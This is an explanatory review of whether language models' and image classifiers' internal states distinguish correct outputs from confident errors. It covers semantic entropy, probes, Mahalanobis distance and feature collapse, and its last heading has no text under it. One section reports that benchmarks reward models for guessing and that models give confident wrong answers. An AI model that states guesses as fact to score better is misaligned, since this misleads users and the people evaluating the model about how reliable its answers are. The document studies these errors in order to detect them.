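# Whether a neural network's internal state distinguishes correct outputs from confident errors

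## The question and the measures used to answer it

A confident error is a wrong output that the system's output signals indicate is likely right. These signals are the probability the system gave to its output, the agreement between repeated attempts and, if the system writes text, the confidence it states. Image classifiers and language models (the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) both make such errors. Research on language models usually calls them hallucinations, a term that also covers false or unsupported outputs for which the signals clearly indicate low confidence.

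For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what the abbreviation PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave a quite different expansion, and all three were wrong. A reader who did not already know the answer could not tell from DeepSeek's wording that its reply was incorrect.

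A model computes many intermediate numbers before it produces a reply, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them. These numbers might differ depending on whether the model is using a fact it learned or filling a gap in what it learned. They might also look much the same, since on one view the same process produces both right and wrong outputs, and the only difference is whether they match the outside world.

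### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text often three or four characters long. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a new list for every token, using the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. It typically has thousands of entries, and a single entry seldom has a meaning a person could name.

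The model uses the top hidden state at the final position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next. The token probability is the probability the model gave to the token drawn. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. This product shrinks with length, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.35, even though each was highly probable. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. They concede that averaging has little theoretical justification.

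Token sampling is the only random step in generating an answer. If a model answers the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly another time, its hidden states up to the end of the prompt are identical in both runs, so they cannot be used to tell the two answers apart. Measurements of those states can at best predict how often the model will answer the prompt correctly. The hidden states can differ between the two runs only after the texts diverge.

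### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Suppose a signal gives each output a score, with higher scores for outputs more likely to be correct. The usual measure of its performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one, counting a tie as half. For example, suppose three correct outputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and a useless one has an AUROC of 0.5.

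AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five leaves it at 0.83, so it cannot show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. A signal is calibrated if its scores match the chance of being right in this way. Some confident errors remain even when a signal is calibrated, since one in ten of the answers scored at 0.9 will be wrong.

A detector can have a high AUROC over all errors by catching the hesitant ones, even if it misses confident ones. In the example, the signal ranks the wrong output at 0.7 badly, and that is the dangerous error.

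### Agreement in meaning

Token probability measures how likely a particular wording was, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability of one answer, so a model can look unsure when only its phrasing varies. To deal with this, Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which measures how spread out the probability is across meanings.

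The procedure starts with ten sampled answers to one question. A language model then checks pairs of answers for entailment: if A implies B and B implies A, given the question, the two go into one cluster. Each cluster gets a probability p, either from the token probabilities of its members or, in the simpler discrete version, from its share of the ten samples. The semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p ln p,

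summed over the clusters. If ten samples split 5, 3 and 2 over three meanings, this is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten identical samples give 0, and so do ten that differ only in wording. Ten different meanings give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of task and model, using open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings. The measure detects errors that change when the model answers the same question again. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutation of the KRAS protein and sometimes a neighbouring one.

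Semantic entropy can raise false alarms. One model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 on some draws and to 1 October 1998 on others, and the clustering step counted these as two meanings, so a correct answer was flagged. A more serious problem is that the measure misses self-consistent errors. A wrong answer that the model repeats on all ten draws has a semantic entropy of 0, the same as a fact the model has learned well.

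### Why models state errors with confidence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of hallucination. It has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Spelling follows recurring patterns, while a private person's birthday may appear once or never. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the paper proves that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes error-free training text and a nearly calibrated model, and it covers the model before any later correction.

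This bound follows from a more general one. A classifier can sort valid statements from random false ones by applying a cut-off to the model's output probability. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms. The classifier uses only output probabilities, so the result does not limit what hidden states might reveal. No internal signal can supply a birthday that was missing from the training text, but a hidden state could still indicate that the name is unfamiliar, and that alone would be enough to predict that the date is wrong.

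Later training is supposed to remove such errors, but most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing a birthday, which has one chance in 365 of earning the point, while abstaining has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is positive only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right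 is above 75%.

The 2026 paper compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them, 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2%, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong, so it was less accurate but made about a quarter as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, it declined only 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%.

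With the penalty, GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. Lifting the penalty raised the share of questions it answered by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly by only about 6. If its other answers stayed much the same, then by this rough calculation fewer than one in ten of the answers it had been withholding were right. Something in the model's computation therefore tracked which answers were more likely to be right, even if it was only the obscurity of the question.

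The incentive account explains flat, assured wording better than it explains high probability or agreement between samples. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday spreads its probability over the calendar. DeepSeek-V3 did roughly this when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Each date sounds certain, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing. Later training can make this sign less reliable, because calibration is often good after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers. An error that a model repeats with high probability may have a different cause, such as a falsehood common in the training text.

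In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) set out to count how often a model's wording gives no warning of an error. They put 142 factual questions to five models with public weights: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Of the questions, 78 were general (trivia and school geography) and 64 were specialist (clinical knowledge, two items of law, and items from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions). They asked each question in full and again without the detail that identifies its subject, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". The models asked for clarification on a third of the reduced questions and answered nearly all the rest. Among attempted answers, 39.1% were wrong for the full questions and 52.0% for the reduced ones.

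Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. Hedges were more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%), but hedging predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.56. Most right and wrong answers contained no hedge, so most pairs of one right and one wrong answer tie, which keeps the AUROC close to 0.5.

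Nearly all of the answers counted as having "no hedge" fell into a middle category that includes both plain statements and weak hedges such as "likely". Only 2.1% of wrong answers used words like "definitely". The instruction to answer concisely may also have reduced hedging. The study did not measure how many of the errors were confident in the other senses, because the service that ran the models returned no token probabilities and Sadi and colleagues did not run their planned test of repeated answers.

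### Probes and what they establish

Where wording, probability and agreement all fail to flag an error, the hidden state is what remains. The standard tool for reading it is a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and predicts a label, here whether the output is correct. The language model itself stays as it is. A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b,

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. It multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds b. A fixed formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), then turns the score into a probability. For a toy hidden state (2, −1, 0.5) with weights (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = −0.3, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the probability of a correct output is 0.62.

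Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that do best on outputs already labelled right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). With σ for the formula above, a typical loss, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) sets out for a probe of grammatical sentences, is

−(1/N) Σ [y ln σ(w·h + b) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(w·h + b))] + α‖w‖².

The toy output adds 0.47 to the sum if it was correct and 0.97 if it was wrong, so the optimiser adjusts the weights to bring the probe's predictions closer to the true labels. The last term penalises large weights, which matters because a hidden state often has more entries than there are labelled outputs, and a probe with that many weights can fit even randomly assigned labels.

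*LUMOS* (2026) uses a representative method. For each question, the researchers take one correct and one incorrect answer, where possible using an incorrect answer that the model itself generated. They run each answer through the model and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer. They then fit a separate probe for each layer, choose the layer with the best AUROC on development data, and report scores on test data. If the correct answers come from a reference list and the incorrect ones from the model, a probe can succeed by detecting differences in style rather than correctness.

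A probe's AUROC should therefore usually be compared with that of a simple baseline rather than with 0.5. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last prompt token predicted whether a program would pass its tests, before the model had written any of it, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, well below the probe but enough to match a good part of its lead over chance. Probes also generalize poorly. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on final hidden states, using 400 questions per dataset. It averaged 0.687, well below semantic entropy, and did even worse on questions from datasets it had not seen.

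*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check on probes in which researchers retrain the probe on scrambled labels and subtract the new accuracy from the original. Linear probes tend to show a large difference in accuracy, while more complex probes often do nearly as well on scrambled labels, a sign that they memorise. The check suits labels that attach to single words, but correctness is usually a property of a whole sentence, and it is less clear how to apply the check to such properties.

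There are three separate questions: whether the hidden states of correct and incorrect outputs differ systematically, whether an outside observer can detect the difference, and whether the model uses it. A probe that works on new questions shows that a detectable difference exists. A probe that fails shows rather little, because a linear probe can miss a nonlinear difference, or there may be too few labelled examples. Neither result shows whether the model uses the difference. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a property that did not help with the task the model had learned.

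Models do not always use the correct answers that can be read from their internal states. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence about 97% of the time on yes/no questions about cause and effect, in cases where the model's output was right about half the time and fell back on common sense. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer found the correct value in 73.9% of trials in which the model had just output a wrong one. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the model ranks an answer perfectly by internal measures but would hardly ever produce it, even with repeated sampling.

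A monitor can catch errors by reading a difference in the hidden state between correct answers and wrong ones given confidently, even if the model itself doesn't use that difference. To show that the model uses it, researchers need an intervention, in which they alter the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. Such experiments are hard to do well. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an intervention that failed the paper's own preliminary check, and does not count it as evidence against earlier causal findings.

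## Image classifiers that are certain about unfamiliar images

An image classifier is a simpler case than a language model, because it gives one answer from a fixed list and involves no random sampling. Researchers call the classifier's last hidden state before the output, often several hundred entries long, the image's features. A final linear step computes a score f for each class from the features, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

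p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_j), summed over all classes j.

The class with the highest probability is the answer, and that top probability is the usual measure of confidence.

A classifier of handwritten digits has no "none of these" option, so it will assign a photograph of a shoe to one of the ten digits. It could spread its probability evenly, at 10% each, but it often doesn't. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an early test in which a digit classifier was given random noise, and its top probability averaged 91%.

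### Why confidence grows far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that high confidence is almost unavoidable if an input is extreme enough. The proof covers networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each unit in such a network applies ReLU to a weighted sum. As long as none of these sums changes sign, the whole computation is linear, so each class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The sign changes divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights and constants.

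Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, so that αx moves outward along a straight ray. The regions are convex, which means that a ray cannot leave one and later re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually reach a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k·x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are that region's weights and constant for the class. Each score is now a straight line in α. The line with the steepest upward slope ends up above all the others, and its lead keeps growing. Dividing the softmax formula through by e^(f_k) shows that only these leads matter:

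p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ e^−(f_k − f_j)), summed over the other classes j.

As the leads grow, every term in the sum shrinks to 0 and p_k tends to 1. With two classes, a slope difference of 0.5 and zero constants, p_k is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5α)), which is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.92 at α = 5 and 0.993 at α = 10. The calculation does not use the distance between the input and the training data.

The theorem fails only if two classes tie for the steepest slope, which happens for a negligible set of inputs in a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to calibrate a classifier, does not prevent the effect, because a larger α offsets the division. Some other designs avoid it. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose class scores fade with distance from the training points, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those points.

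Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments give partial evidence that the problem also occurs within that range. They took images of random noise and found the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They then moved the pixels back into the valid range, and confidence stayed above 95% for about 99% or more of the images. The effect was milder for real photographs. The CIFAR-10 classifier's top probability averaged 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes.

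As a remedy, they also trained the classifier to assign equal probability to every class on noise images. This lowered the average on house numbers to 0.26, but the average stayed at 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related set with different objects. The training helped with images that look nothing like the training data but did little for those that resemble it.

Some inputs have no fixed range. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) reports that in its forecasts, which take time as an input, the limiting behaviour already appears a few years beyond the data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that people often overstate the scope of such results, which concern ReLU networks. But other networks can be overconfident too. The digit classifier that averaged 91% confidence on noise used a smooth relative of ReLU, which the theorem does not cover.

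### Detection by distance between features

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores. The network's features also carry information about how well the image fits any class at all. As an input x is scaled up to αx, the features of a ReLU network eventually grow in proportion to α too, so they normally move ever further from the training features. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) gives a proof that, under some technical conditions, the density of the training features at αx tends to zero as α grows.

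A classifier can be nearly certain of a class even when an image is far from that class's training images, as an example with a single feature shows. Suppose the feature averages 0 for training images of cats and 4 for trucks, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. In a new image, the feature has a value of 12. Its squared distance is 144 from the cat average and 64 from the truck average. If both classes are equally common, the odds in favour of a truck are e^((144 − 64)/2), or e^40 to 1, so the probability rounds to 1. But the image is 8 standard deviations from the average truck, and hardly any real truck would be that far out.

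Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this idea into a detector. They compute the average feature list μ_c of the training images in each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around their class averages. For a new image with features h, the score is

M = −min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

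The expression after the minimum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to how much the features normally vary in that direction. If two features vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 2 in the first adds 4 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 0.5 in the second adds 25. A low M means the image is far from every class. The method does not require retraining the classifier.

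Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. AUROC here measures how well a score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, whether or not the classifier's answers are right. The top probability had an AUROC of 0.899 and the Mahalanobis score 0.939. Adjusting each image slightly before scoring and taking a weighted sum of scores from several layers raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 0.991. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, the top probability detected 32% of the house numbers, the plain Mahalanobis score 55% and the version with both additions 96%.

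Those results are from 2018, but the approach is still in use. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, rank Mahalanobis detectors among the most effective for large image sets, although their performance varies a lot between classifiers. They trace this variation to differences in the norm (length) of the feature vector. Dividing each vector by its norm before computing the distance consistently improved detection across 44 models. *MahaVar* (2026) refines this version further. In theory, the division makes inputs far along a ray harder to detect, because it removes the growth in norm that distinguishes them. For images, the improvement probably outweighs this loss, because pixel values are bounded.

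Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that the whole approach treats distance from the training features as if it were unfamiliarity. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and those features may not mark an image of something new as new. They argue that some of the resulting errors are irreducible, even with larger models and more data.

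### When different images have the same features

Feature collapse is the extreme form of this problem. Suppose two classes differ only in the first of two input numbers, and a network learns to keep the first number and drop the second. The inputs (3, 0) and (3, 50) then both have the feature 3, even if every training input had a second number close to 0. Dropping the second number does not reduce the classifier's accuracy on familiar inputs.

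No method that uses only those features can recover the lost information. If h(x) = h(x′), then g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)) for every function g, whether it is a distance score, a linear probe or a large network with unlimited training examples. Activations in earlier layers may still differ, which might partly explain why Lee and colleagues got better results by combining layers. If the inputs are identical and only the world has changed, the activations are the same at every layer.

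van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate collapse with a network trained on two clusters of points in a plane. It squeezed the plane almost into a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. They then tested classifiers whose confidence is supposed to fall with distance from the training features. One of these had an accuracy of 93.6% on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.498, no better than chance.

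To prevent collapse, they require distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

K₁·d(x, x′) ≤ d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ K₂·d(x, x′),

where K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower bound rules out collapse, because different inputs must have different features, and the upper bound keeps small changes to an image from causing large jumps. They approximate this condition by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input and adding connections that carry the input past the layer. With these changes the AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959. They also switched to a different network architecture, so the constraint may not deserve all the credit. A second classifier of the same type went from 0.876 to 0.958, which suggests that the damage from collapse varies a good deal even without the constraint. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026),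 a review, repeats the warning that methods of this kind are sensitive to architecture and training.

Ordinary training pushes features toward collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects this with neural collapse, in which images of the same class tend to end up with nearly identical features. Near-collapse leaves some difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, but distance scores can still miss it. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) analyses the case where the two differ only in directions in which the features hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance should magnify such differences, since a variance of 0.0001 multiplies a squared deviation by 10,000. But researchers usually add a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, and a constant of 0.01 cuts the multiplier to about 99. The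 paper shows that distance scores on the same features then fail together. It leaves open whether another kind of score could recover the difference.

Someone can also cause collapse deliberately, since a person who builds an image to mislead a classifier can often make it mislead the detector too.

### Unfamiliar images and ordinary mistakes

Most of the results above are about recognising unfamiliar images, which is a different task from recognising wrong answers. A classifier can correctly label an ape whose species was absent from the training data. It can also mistake a cat for a dog in an ordinary, blurry photo. If the features of that photo lie among those of the training dogs, a distance score will rate the wrong answer as normal.

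In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the two tasks separately and used the top probability as a baseline for both. On familiar images, the top probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97 on digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. Wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average top probability of 80%, but right answers usually had a higher one.

The spread of the output probabilities and the density of training features around an image detect different kinds of uncertainty. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on clear digits and on ambiguous ones that could be read as two different numbers. The spread of the output probabilities separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. Feature density didn't, but it separated both from pictures of clothing if the network was constrained against feature collapse.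 For the clothing, the output probabilities could be spread out or concentrated, and networks trained on the same data could differ on the same picture.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) objected that many researchers said their methods would catch wrong answers but tested only whether they caught unfamiliar images. Their benchmark, published in 2023, applies the same tests to methods designed for either task. It covers six image sets, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples, and several kinds of change to the images. Each method's score is the error rate among the images it accepts, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. The table gives some results for a vision transformer (an image network with the same general design as a language model) trained on CIFAR-100.

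| Test images | Top probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted, e.g. by blur or noise | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New kinds of object within known groups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The rates for new classes are high because every answer on such images is wrong. The Mahalanobis score helps with some of these images, but it does worse on images the classifier could label correctly. No method in the benchmark beat the top probability over a realistic range of failures. One of these methods, ConfidNet, resembles a probe because it is an add-on network trained to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. It cut the average error rate on familiar tissue samples from 1.0% to 0.5%, but raised it on familiar wildlife photographs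 from 6.2% to 14.3%.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding causes some of the top probability's weakness. When one class is far ahead, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1, so all such images tie, even though their class scores still contain the information needed to rank them. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for separating right and wrong answers from 0.86 to 0.95.

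Work from 2026 mostly supports the benchmark's conclusion. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describes the top probability as a strong baseline that more complex alternatives rarely beat, and cites a medical benchmark in which no single score was always best. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats wrong answers and unfamiliar images as complementary problems and scores classifiers on both together.

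Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, suggest that feature distances add so little to the top probability because training concentrates the differences between classes in the directions that the output layer uses. A distance computed over all the features therefore mostly measures how clearly an image belongs to one class, which the top probability already measures. In their experiments, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all the training data improved the AUROC of a distance score by 5.6 percentage points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with the top probability.

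Their own detector finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and discards those directions. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the new image to the 100th nearest training image of its predicted class. It then combines this distance with the top probability, using a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

Shin and Kim tested the combined detector on altered and unusual versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With one vision transformer, the AUROC for telling right from wrong answers was 0.854 for the top probability, 0.423 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.855 for the combined detector. The Mahalanobis score did worse than guessing, so wrong answers tended to look more typical than right ones. The combined detector helped more where the top probability was weaker. With EfficientNet-B4,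 for example, it raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.841. It matched or beat the top probability in 379 of 385 test conditions, though usually by a small margin. These figures cover hesitant errors as well as confident ones.

Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method cannot catch an error on an image whose features are typical of the wrong class in every direction. For these cases, they suggest adding other signals, such as the distance to the boundary between classes or measurements from the raw image.

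## Probes that tell right from wrong short answers

A classifier's features added little to its top probability as a way to tell correct outputs from errors. Output probability is a weaker baseline for a language model, because the probability of a sentence also depends on its length and on how common its words are. Work on probes for true and false text largely goes back to Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They reasoned that a model needs to represent whether a statement is true in order to predict the text after it. For example, a passage that claims the sun orbits the Earth may well go on to call this an old misconception, while one that says the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to the other planets.

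They also explained how a model could write a statement that its hidden states then indicate is false. The model generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones, so a likely beginning can leave few true endings. "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural start, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong.

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, for instance by giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They ran each statement through a language model and recorded the hidden states at five layers. For each layer, they trained a small neural network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test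 topic.

With OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, the probe on the best of the five layers averaged 71% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. Accuracy ranged from 61% on statements about animals to 81% on statements about cities. The same model reached only 54% when it was given a few labelled examples and asked to label the statements itself. The average for the second model, Llama 2 7B, was 83%.

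Most of these statements came from tables, and the model only read them. A monitor has to classify answers that the model generated itself, including errors to which the model assigned enough probability to generate them.

### Finding the answer inside a reply

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on models' own answers, with a separate probe at every layer and token position. They used Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, each in a base version and an "instruct" version tuned to follow instructions. Their ten datasets included trivia, film roles, arithmetic, the sentiment of film reviews and the meaning of ambiguous pronouns. The models could answer at any length and always chose the most probable next token. Orgad and colleagues labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, and left out refusals.

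When a model replies in free text, researchers must choose which token to probe. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues define such exact answer tokens as those that, if altered, would change the answer's correctness, regardless of the text that follows. For open questions, their program first searches the reply for the reference answer. If it finds no match, it prompts Mistral-7b-instruct to copy out the short answer, and it drops the question if five attempts fail.

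Across nearly all models and datasets, the probes' AUROC was fairly high just after the question, fell as the reply began, peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose slightly again towards the end. Probes on the middle and later layers usually performed best.

Orgad and colleagues did not test why the peak occurs there, but part of the reason is that hidden states from before the answer can at best predict how often the model will get the question right. "Hartford" is the first token whose hidden state can reflect both the question and the chosen answer. If an answer has several tokens, only the last token's state can reflect the whole answer, and the last answer token worked better than the first.

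It is harder to explain why the signal weakens afterwards, since later hidden states can draw on earlier ones. The later states may mostly encode information for predicting the rest of the sentence, and less about correctness.

### How much better than token probability

The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7b-instruct on three of the datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, Math contains arithmetic word problems, and Winobias tests whether a model can work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. A logit is the raw score that the softmax formula turns into a token probability.

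| Signal | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probe, last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Lowest probability, exact answer tokens | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, whole reply | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

On TriviaQA and Math, using the answer token improves error detection from both logits and probes. Comparing a probe on the answer with logits taken over the whole reply would therefore exaggerate the value of hidden states.

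Winobias is the most relevant of the three to confident errors. A typical item is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", where "she" is the developer. Language models often choose the profession that fits a gender stereotype instead. Since the lowest answer probability has an AUROC of only 0.57, the model must have given its wrong answers nearly as much probability as its right ones. The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones well, but it already had an AUROC of 0.82 at the end of the question. Much of its success therefore probably comes from recognising sentences on which the model tends to fail, which an observer might be able to do from the wording alone.

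On TriviaQA, the probe outperformed the lowest answer probability only in the instruct versions of Mistral and Llama. In the base versions, the probability scored 0.85 for Mistral and 0.82 for Llama, and the probe scored 0.84 and 0.82. In the instruct versions, the probability's score fell to 0.74 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, while the probe scored 0.85 and 0.83. Instruction tuning seems to have made the output probabilities lose some information about correctness that remained in the hidden states. However, the tuned models also gave different answers and received different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

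Orgad and colleagues' probe beat every baseline for the six combinations of model and dataset in their main comparison. They describe the probe as better than every baseline, but their full results contain exceptions besides TriviaQA. When base Mistral judged whether one sentence follows from another, the average logit of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

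Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a small neural network, while Orgad and colleagues used a linear probe. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared the two kinds. The study used versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits per weight so that they fit on a home graphics card. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the linear probe's AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 1.000, and the nonlinear probe's AUROC was within 0.01 of it every time.

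Each test set had only about 80 items, and scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.025, so the small differences between the probes mean little. Still, the results make a large nonlinear advantage unlikely on these datasets. The nonlinear probe was sometimes more accurate at the fixed cut-off of 0.5. For Mistral on simple invented statements, for example, its accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 91.3% for the linear probe. But the AUROCs were almost equal, which means the linear probe ranked statements about as well, and its lower accuracy probably came from a badly placed cut-off.

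Aiersilan took pairs of right and wrong answers from each benchmark, such as "Paris" and "Berlin" after "The capital of France is", and recorded the hidden states as the model read them. The models did not generate these answers themselves, which explains why none of the methods based on repeated sampling had an AUROC above 0.541. Those methods draw new answers to the prompt and measure how much they vary, without using the supplied answer. A right and a wrong answer to the same prompt therefore get much the same score, so the AUROC has to be close to 0.5. Aiersilan gives the same explanation and does not treat the result as evidence against sampling.

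The choice of answers also limits what the high probe scores mean. A model would rarely write that Berlin is the capital of France, so a probe that flags this statement when the model reads it may still miss the errors the model itself makes. The probes' best scores on a public benchmark, 0.997 or above, came from HaluEval-QA. Other language models had written the wrong answers in that benchmark, perhaps in a style the probes could detect.

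### Transfer between tasks

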